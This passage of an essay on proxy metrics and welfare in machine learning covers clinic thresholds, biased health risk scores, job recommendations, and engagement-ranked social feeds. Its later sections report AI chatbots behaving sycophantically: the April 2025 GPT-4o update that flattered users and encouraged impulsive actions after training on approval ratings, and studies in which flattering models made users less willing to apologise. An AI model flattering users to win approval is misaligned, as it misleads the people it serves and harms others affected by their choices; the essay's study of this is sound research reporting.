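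Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a range of metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people the system affects most. In the recommendation example, adding diversity to a proxy made up of revenue and engagement quality raises the final total value from 14.1 to 17.3, with each of the three ending at about 5.8. But well-being still falls to zero, and the total is slightly below the 17.6 at which the feed began. Users would probably notice the loss of well-being before it appeared on any dashboard, which is a good reason to involve them.

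## Why can a more accurate system lead to worse decisions?

A hospital can check an AI tool against patients' eventual diagnoses, which avoids some of the problems with proxies. But even when accuracy is measured correctly, the tool with the higher score can be the wrong choice. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It counts all mistakes equally, and it doesn't depend on whether the model was built to predict the right thing, or whether anyone can improve the outcome by acting on the prediction.

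### When some errors cost more than others

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom are ill. Missing an ill person causes 20 units of harm, and a false alarm, which sends a healthy person for a needless test, causes 1. A model that flags nobody classifies the 950 healthy people correctly, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but its 50 missed cases cause 1,000 units of harm. A second model finds 45 of the 50 ill people and raises 95 false alarms. It makes 100 errors, so it is only 90 per cent accurate, but its errors cause (5 × 20) + (95 × 1) = 195 units of harm.

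| Rule | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Second model | 5 | 95 | 90% | 195 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

Even flagging everybody, which is wrong 95 per cent of the time, costs less than flagging nobody.

Most models of this kind produce a probability, and the clinic decides how high it must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a person is ill. Not flagging that person has an expected cost of 20p, and flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

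20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21,

which is about 4.8 per cent. In general, if a false alarm costs a and a missed case costs b, the cost-minimising threshold is a/(a + b). Maximising accuracy amounts to assuming that a and b are equal, which gives a threshold of one half. A clinic using that threshold would send home someone with a 40 per cent chance of being ill, accepting an expected cost of 8 to avoid one of 0.6.

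LinkedIn's engineers trained their feed ranker with cross-entropy, a penalty that scores the predicted probability rather than a yes or no. It doesn't account for the costs of different errors either. Suppose the second model gives each of its 855 unflagged healthy people a 2 per cent chance of illness, and each of the five ill people it misses a 4 per cent chance. Lowering the 855 from 2 to 0.1 per cent cuts the total penalty by about 16 but changes no decision. Raising the five from 4 to 6 per cent cuts the penalty by only about 2, but it moves them over the threshold and lowers the clinic's cost from 195 to 95. A developer who chose the change that reduced the penalty more would therefore leave the clinic's cost at 195.

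The right threshold also depends on whose costs count. Suppose the clinic bears only 5 of the 20 that a missed case costs, and patients and their families bear the rest. The clinic's own threshold is then 1/6, or about 17 per cent. It sends home someone with a 10 per cent chance of illness, even though flagging that person would cost society 0.9 on average and not flagging costs 2. The clinic therefore orders too few follow-up tests, even though the model's predictions are the same. A clinic that earned a fee for each test might order too many.

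### Should error costs go into the training?

Developers often try to fix this by building the harm from each kind of error into the training objective, for example by making the penalty for underrating an ill person's risk 20 times as large. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice in two applications, and it backfired in both.

The first application was diagnosing conditions from chest X-rays with a deep neural network. The second was sorting the small photographs in CIFAR, a standard set of test images, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each case they chose one class, such as pneumonia or cats, and supposed that errors on images of that class mattered 99 times as much as errors on any other. They trained one version of the model with these weights. They trained another with ordinary cross-entropy and applied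 the weights to its predictions afterwards. With two classes, a learned probability q becomes

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

With a weight of 20 instead of 99, this formula turns a probability of 1/21 into one half, so adjusting the prediction and then picking the more likely class gives the same decision as using the clinic's threshold.

Autor and colleagues repeated each comparison five times and judged both versions by the weighted loss, which the first version had been trained to minimise. The version trained without the weights still had a lower weighted loss, by an average of 7 per cent when pneumonia was the important class, 15 per cent for maple trees and 27 per cent for cats. The effect on classifications was smaller. A score that weighted correct answers by their importance rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, barely changed for cats and did not change for enlarged hearts. Weighted training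 seems to be a mistake in these applications, though often a minor one.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks that training combines: learning to tell images apart and choosing what to report given what has been learned. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. If the model has learned that an X-ray has a 50 per cent chance of showing pneumonia, the best report under the weights is 99.0 per cent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the best report is 99.9 per cent. Since the two reports are nearly the same, the model gains little by learning to distinguish the two X-rays. If only errors on X-rays that show pneumonia counted, the model could avoid any penalty by reporting pneumonia every time, without learning to tell the images apart.

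Later adjustment worked better in the experiments, but they don't directly show that weaker incentives to learn were the reason. In theory, the weights strengthen the incentive to learn when the probability is very low, so weighted training might do better on some problems where the early learning is easy. The costs still have to be taken into account at some stage, because a model trained without weights and never adjusted did significantly worse on the weighted objective than the one trained with them.

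A training objective therefore does not have to match the operator's goal, and training directly on that goal can serve the operator worse. Adjusting the decision after training also keeps the value judgement separate from the prediction. If the clinic decides that its threshold should be 1/21 rather than 1/6, it can change that number without retraining anything. Research on fairness, including an economic model of regulation by Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues, has often reached a similar conclusion.

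### Predicting the wrong thing

Changing the decision threshold cannot fix a model that predicts the wrong event. The best-known example comes from American health care, where many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

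The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Sick people tend to cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, the software scored Black patients as lower risks.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than the White patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. For its programme of extra help, the hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. They calculated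 that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving the extra help from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

A routine accuracy check would have missed the problem because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes in revisiting the case. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this makes a mismeasured target harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

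Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), which also repeats their warning that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. Other researchers have built tools to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* tested one that compares possible targets, using total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The tool could identify the least biased target from the records of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available.

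The case is usually described as unfair, but it is also wasteful if sicker patients gain more from the programme, because some places then go to people who benefit less than those left out. The type of failure depends on what the health system wanted. If it wanted to help the sickest patients, cost was a poor proxy and the harm came from a measurement gap. If it mainly wanted to cut its own spending, cost was close to the right target and the harm came from a private-social gap.

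Better prediction can make this kind of mistake worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows how this can happen in software that estimates someone's risk of committing a crime. Developers can't observe crimes directly, so they train the software to predict arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested, because the heavy policing continues. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

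Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, roughly, a developer should leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, however, more information generally helps, as most developers assume. A developer who can't observe the true outcome can't check the second correlation. When the researchers analysed 25,918 real felony arrests from a large US county, they had to simulate future offences under a range of assumptions. A developer in the same position has to rely on a theory of how the proxy came about, and more arrest data won't show whether that theory is right.

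### The gap between predicting an outcome and improving it

Even a system that predicts the right outcome can direct help to the wrong people. The care management programmes were based on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Suppose a programme has 100 places and must choose between two groups of 100 patients. Patients in the first group have a 40 per cent chance of an emergency admission, which the programme would lower to 38 per cent. Those in the second have a 20 per cent chance, which it would lower to 10 per cent. A perfect ranking by risk would fill the programme with the first group and prevent two admissions, while choosing the second group would prevent ten. More accurate estimates of risk cannot fix this, because the decision depends on how much the programme would reduce each patient's risk.

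*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls this the problem of intervention versus prediction. Predictive optimization means using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. One example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight consequential applications in detail.

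Wang and colleagues are replying in part to an influential argument by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems need only a good prediction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying it doesn't affect the rain and its benefit is obvious. Wang and colleagues answer that few real policy problems are like this. In their analysis, they found none in which a decision-maker could identify the best intervention without working out what causes what.

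Acting on predictions can also change how people behave. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenagers and 10 per cent more teenage drivers. But families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass start to see themselves as safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the gains. This hypothetical example shows only how such a policy could fail.

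Altogether they raise seven objections, including that the cost of letting people contest decisions reduces the promised savings. They find at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight applications. They conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate, and that developers should have to show a system isn't harmful, rather than critics having to show that it is.

The argument about causes supports only part of this strong conclusion. A system can be worth using without finding the best intervention, as long as it does better than the alternative, which may be a tired official or a crude rule that is also untested. If patients at higher risk usually benefit more from the intervention, ranking patients by risk will beat choosing them at random. An accuracy score can't show whether they do, but a trial can often provide that evidence. Asking developers for it seems reasonable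 when the stakes are high.

The clinic's threshold depended on a similar hidden assumption, that treatment prevents all the harm of a missed case. Only then is finding an ill person worth 20. If treatment prevents half the harm, finding a case is worth 10 and the threshold rises to 1/11. If treatment does nothing, the clinic should flag nobody, and the 95 per cent accurate model is the right one. In the English chest X-ray trial, faster reports brought no detectable improvement in the time to diagnosis, so a clinic can't take the benefit for granted.

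### Job recommendations in France

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compares several targets for recommending vacancies to job seekers at France Travail, the French public employment service. It starts with two rankings. The hiring-based ranking came from a neural network trained on past hires, and mainly reflected the chance that an application would succeed. The preference-based ranking scored each vacancy against the job seeker's profile and stated criteria. Occupation and skills made up two-thirds of this score, with smaller weights on distance, pay, hours and other features.

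The two rankings had little in common. The top vacancy on the hiring-based list ranked 2,027th on average on the preference-based list, and the top vacancy on the preference-based list ranked 4,403rd on the hiring-based list.

For the first experiment, in March 2022, the researchers emailed invitations to 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five randomly assigned methods: the two original rankings and three combinations of them. Each combination kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters of a pool of vacancies by hiring score, then re-ranked those by preference.

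The combination that kept the top half received the highest ratings and the most clicks. Participants clicked on 4.2 per cent of the preference-based recommendations, and the click rate for this combination was about 15 per cent higher. They applied to 0.45 per cent of the preference-based recommendations. The application rate was roughly 16 per cent higher for the hiring-based ranking and for the same combination, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Only three recommendations in the experiment led to a hire.

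The second experiment, in June 2023, had 150,000 invitations and 30,973 participants. It compared the original two rankings with four new ones:

- one that predicted applications;
- one called Vadore.2, which predicted hires but used stated preferences and predicted applications as inputs;
- a combination of Vadore.2 with the preference-based ranking;
- a second hiring-based ranking that used a different machine-learning method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the target.

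Vadore.2 and the application-based ranking each produced about twice as many applications as the preference-based ranking. Hires were again very rare. The ranking that combined Vadore.2 with preferences had about three times the hiring rate of the preference-based one, but this difference too was only weakly significant. No other ranking's hiring rate differed detectably.

Clicks, applications and hires don't directly measure how much a recommendation helps someone, so Bied and colleagues built a model of job search. In the model, people come across vacancies one at a time. Applying takes effort and rejection is unpleasant, so a vacancy with a low chance of success must offer a better job to be worth the attempt. Let a be the chance that a person applies for a vacancy and p the chance that the application succeeds. Under the model's assumptions, the value to that person of seeing the vacancy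 is proportional to

−p × log(1 − a).

This is the product of the chance of applying, the chance of success and the average gain from getting a job the person chose to apply for. The average gain rises with a, because people are more likely to apply for jobs they would gain more from. Three invented vacancies show how the rankings can differ.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of success if they apply | Chance of applying and being hired | Welfare score (× 100) |
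|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1.00% | 1.39 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 2.00% | 2.23 |
| C | 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 1.28 |

The welfare score puts B first, but a system that predicts applications puts A first, and one that predicts success after applying puts C first. Ranking by the combined chance of applying and being hired is also slightly off, because it puts C above A. A perfectly accurate predictor of any of these events could give job seekers a worse list than a rougher estimate of the welfare score.

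In the French data, however, the last of these discrepancies almost disappeared. People applied to fewer than 1 per cent of recommendations, and when applications are that rare, the third factor hardly varies. At an application rate of 0.4 per cent, it changes the score by about 0.2 per cent. Ranking by the combined chance of applying and being hired was therefore nearly as good as ranking by welfare. Bied and colleagues expect a larger gap where recommendations influence people's behaviour more, as they may in feeds ranked by engagement.

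To compare the rankings on welfare, they estimated the score from one half of the second experiment and applied it to the other half. Vadore.2 came close to the best list the model could have produced, and the application-based ranking was a little behind. The other three new or hiring-based rankings did less well, but all beat the preference-based one. The experiments also supported the model's main behavioural prediction. Across 499,200 recommendations in the two experiments, people were more likely to apply when a vacancy suited their preferences better and when they had a better chance of getting it.

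The welfare comparison deserves some caution because the researchers built the score from the outputs of the algorithms they were testing. The score draws most heavily on Vadore.2 and the application-based ranking, the two that scored highest. The experiments also had no control group, so they compare recommendations with one another and can't show whether any of them was better than no recommendation.

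The model also includes only the welfare of job seekers, not employers, and it considers each job seeker separately. If the service recommends the same vacancy to 50 people, each applicant lowers the others' chances, and the ranking does not account for this externality. A ranking could be close to ideal for each job seeker and still be some way from socially efficient.

### Should machine learning aim at welfare?

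Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, want researchers to do this kind of analysis whenever they apply machine learning to people. They define welfare much as Kasy does, as a weighted average of the benefits to each person. Accuracy is the special case in which everyone has the same weight and gains 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from an incorrect one. On this view, a developer who maximises accuracy has already chosen a welfare function, perhaps without noticing. In the clinic, flagging nobody scored highest under that function.

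Rosenfeld and Xu's main example is a school that can fund help for only some of the students preparing for a graduation exam. The school trains a model on past programmes to predict which students the help will benefit. Predicting benefit is better than predicting the risk of failing, but the model's accuracy still leaves out a good deal. Some of the chosen students may decline, leaving places unused. Others may compete to look suitable. Passing the exam may also matter far more to one student than to another. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that developers should ask what is scarce, who gets it and how people will respond, as routinely as they now ask whether a model will work on new data.

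Even so, engineers could leave welfare out of the training and build accurate predictors, while policymakers decide how to use them. Rosenfeld and Xu doubt that this division of labour will be enough, partly because predictions change how people behave. The results of Autor and colleagues support it, at least for classifying images, where nobody reacts to the prediction. They suggest that people should judge and use a model according to its effects on welfare, but need not include welfare in the loss function.

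A harder objection is that accuracy is much easier to measure. A developer with stored predictions and outcomes can compute it in seconds. Rosenfeld and Xu concede that even estimating welfare is "far from trivial". It requires comparing benefits between people, which critics of welfare economics have long disputed. It also depends on what would have happened under a different decision, so an evaluator must either control the decisions or estimate the missing outcomes. Most studies so far have relied on real data and simulated behaviour. The French researchers observed actual hires, but they needed a national employment service, nearly 50,000 participants and a theory of job search, and there were still too few hires to tell most of the rankings apart. A welfare estimate is also a proxy, and heavy optimisation could exploit its errors as it could with any other proxy.

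A rough estimate is often enough to choose between systems, though. The clinic may not know whether a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. But the second model is better than flagging nobody if a missed case is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and better than flagging everybody if it is less than 171 times as bad.

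## What happens when the metric is attention or approval?

Unlike a clinic, which eventually learns which of its patients were ill, a social media platform never learns whether an evening in the feed did a user any good, and a chatbot's developer rarely hears how the chatbot's advice turned out. The platform and the developer both rely on quick reactions, such as clicks, replies, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. These are easy to collect and often informative, but they can miss what users later regret, and they leave out most of the effects on other people.

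### How a feed turns reactions into a ranking

Other large platforms rank posts much as LinkedIn does, by a weighted sum of predicted actions, but they usually keep the weights secret. Twitter (now X) published its weights in March 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this a first for a major platform. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply counted 27 times as much, and a reply counted 75 times as much if the tweet's author answered it.

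A post's score is 0.5 times the chance of a like, plus the chance of a retweet, plus 27 times the chance of a reply.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.255 |
| A provocative political claim | 2% | 1% | 3% | 0.830 |

The political claim scores more than three times as high, although the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. Even if the user were certain to like the photo, its score would rise only to 0.655. A reply counts the same whether it congratulates or insults the author.

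Users can influence the ranking a little by giving negative feedback. Narayanan noted that Twitter gave a high weight to feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". He also welcomed that Twitter apparently did not predict whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling, since people pause over trashy posts that they would never choose to share. But platforms often change their formulas. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026. Documentation of that code on Mintlify describes the same weighted sum, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting an author, but the predicted actions now include pausing.

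### What people react to and what they say they want

Economists distinguish *revealed* preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from *stated* preferences, which people report. Ranking content by engagement treats revealed preferences as users' true preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this favours impulse over reflection because fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A model trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn them best, even if nobody at the company wants to exploit them.

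An obvious objection to this theory is that people may simply like angry posts, since they choose whom to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter designed to separate these explanations. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated all of these tweets in random order, reporting the emotions they saw in each tweet, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

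The table compares ratings of the tweets the algorithm chose with ratings of the most recent tweets. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Rating | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
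| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked. The algorithm made them a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Users' behaviour and stated preferences conflicted mainly over politics, where the algorithm chose tweets that people said they wanted less. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a developer looking at time spent would have seen only an improvement.

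Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common as before. The users' considered preferences seem to have been partisan too, which counts against the view that only impulse divides people.

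A modified version avoided most of this by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one. That greatly reduced hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side. A real platform also has far more than twenty tweets to choose from, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Survey answers can also be inaccurate, since someone may ask for fewer angry posts because it sounds better than the truth.

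The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The comparison with recent tweets may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people found some of the accounts they follow through the algorithm.

### Changing the feed

An audit can show what a feed contains, but finding out what it does to people requires changing it for some of them. William Brady and colleagues did this on Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which ran for eight weeks around the American presidential election of 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds:

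- an engagement-based feed that imitated those of X and Meta;
- a reverse-chronological feed, with the newest posts first;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the small number of people who post most and most extremely.

The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports 57.3 per cent after the election. People on the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. The two accounts contradict each other on the direction of that error.

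Users of the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those on the engagement-based one, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The accounts also differ on how the feed worked, which affects how much credit the redesign deserves. Northwestern University says it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight says it reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts without judging content. If the feed filtered out toxic posts directly, the fall in toxicity is unsurprising and the finding about enjoyment is more interesting.

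The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Few people in the study engaged with the extreme content, but a small, very active minority did, and the ranking spread it to everyone else. Behaviour therefore reveals the preferences of the most active users much better than those of people who scroll past.

Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers did not have to sell advertising. A commercial platform would want to know what a calmer feed costs. In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a co-author of one study describes how 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For a random group of them, it spent six weeks in 2022 hiding toxic posts and comments, defined as any text that an algorithm expected at least two in ten people to find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

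Hiding toxic content cut the time people spent on Facebook each day by about 9 per cent, and they saw and clicked fewer advertisements. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small drop but a costly one for platforms of that size. Some of the lost time went to other sites such as Reddit.

The researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to test whether this left users worse off. More toxic posts made people 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money each person would want for reading similar posts in future, to measure whether reading them was a pleasure or a chore. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts lowered welfare by this measure even though toxicity attracted clicks, which can come from curiosity about something the user would have paid to avoid.

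The commercial penalty may depend on how a platform makes the change. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the same 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two ranked posts higher if a classifier rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and a fifth added news from credible sources.

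Taken together, the alternatives lowered active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in the United States in recent decades. Users also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, but their well-being and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

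A feed designed to be good for society will not necessarily please its users. Participants in Brady's study enjoyed the calmer feed more, while those in the study by Stray and colleagues were a little less happy with theirs, though the two studies differed in design and platform.

### When a chatbot learns from approval

A chatbot that learns from users' ratings can have the same problem, because people sometimes prefer flattery. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*.

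OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The model's training used several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

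A modest increase in the weight given to users' ratings can make training push a model towards flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer does, by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluations and A/B test results and released the update.

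The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B test results look good.

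The A/B test was a weak safeguard partly because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI trained the new model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also used them, among other metrics, to compare it with the old one. If users like flattery, a more flattering model scores higher on both the reward and the test. The expert testers were valuable because their judgement didn't depend on the ratings.

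OpenAI reversed the update within days, despite some embarrassment, so the problem looks mostly like a measurement gap. But OpenAI is the only source for most of this account, and it called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI might not have reversed a milder form of flattery that kept users coming back without making headlines.

### What flattery does to users and to other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the user's side in 51 per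 cent of these cases. A model that rejects half of these verdicts in the user's favour is at least very lenient, even though Reddit users' verdicts aren't a perfect moral standard. Newer models have since appeared and may have different rates.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version set up to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models, and others to a version set up not to be sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 per cent. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10 per cent lower. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves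 in a dispute. Neither changing the chatbot's tone nor telling people that the advice came from a human made a detectable difference.

Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again, and they rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, according to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). An exploratory analysis in that version suggests that the harm may arise partly because the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view.

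These experiments measured intentions shortly after the conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. Some participants may also have been right not to apologise. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the people who got the flattering one were no more likely to be in the right, yet it made them more certain that they were.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share fell well below average when a user's value judgements or actions did become distorted, but stayed above average when a user came to hold distorted beliefs. This pattern is consistent with users feeling regret only after they had acted, and with those misled about the facts often never finding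 out. A developer who trains on ratings from the early part of such conversations would reward the model for creating the risk.

### Harm to users and harm to everyone else

People suffer an internality when they click on posts they would rather not have seen, or take flattering advice and regret it. If a chatbot tells a user that they don't owe their friend an apology, the friend who never gets one suffers an externality. One conversation can cause both harms, and closing the gap between engagement and stated preference fixes only the internality. The simulated Twitter feed gave people more of what they said they wanted but still showed them attacks on their opponents. Similarly, a user might still be glad after a week's thought that the chatbot took their side.

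There is fairly good evidence that feeds show people political posts they don't want. The evidence on whether people spend too long in feeds is much weaker, although this is the usual complaint and the basis of much legal action over addictive design. The experiments above mostly compare one feed with another, which can show that a feed contains too many angry posts. Measuring excessive use would require comparing normal use of a feed with reduced use. If two feeds leave people equally satisfied with life, both could still be taking up an hour too much of their day.

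External harm can spread through what people post. In the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were less toxic, so hiding a toxic post also benefited the readers of later ones. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found, in four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network, that engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common emotional and moralised political posts were, which made them more inclined to write such posts. On Bluesky, however, the feed had no significant effect on people's own behaviour over eight weeks, so the size of this effect on real networks is still unclear.

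One platform's moderation also affects its rivals. People who left Facebook when it became less toxic spent some of the freed time on rival platforms, so Facebook would bear the cost of better moderation while competitors gained some of the traffic. Platforms may therefore invest too little in moderation, according to the ProMarket account.

Effects on public debate are harder to classify as harms. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations.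 It had no significant effect on their well-being or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

A more neutral concern than the shift to the right is that a private company can move political opinion in whichever direction it chooses by adjusting a formula, without the agreement of the people who live with the election result. A political shift in either direction is not a social cost in itself, and no equal-weight sum can settle whether it is good or bad.

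Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not reverse the shift in views. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. This may help to explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss lasting effects from when it was first switched on.

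All of these studies probably miss some of the external harm, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else continues to write for the usual ranking. If a platform changed every user's feed, the incentives for posting would change too. This is one reason Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them.

### What would be lost without personalisation

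Switching off engagement ranking to avoid these effects would also have a drawback, because personalised rankings help people find things they want in catalogues too large to search.

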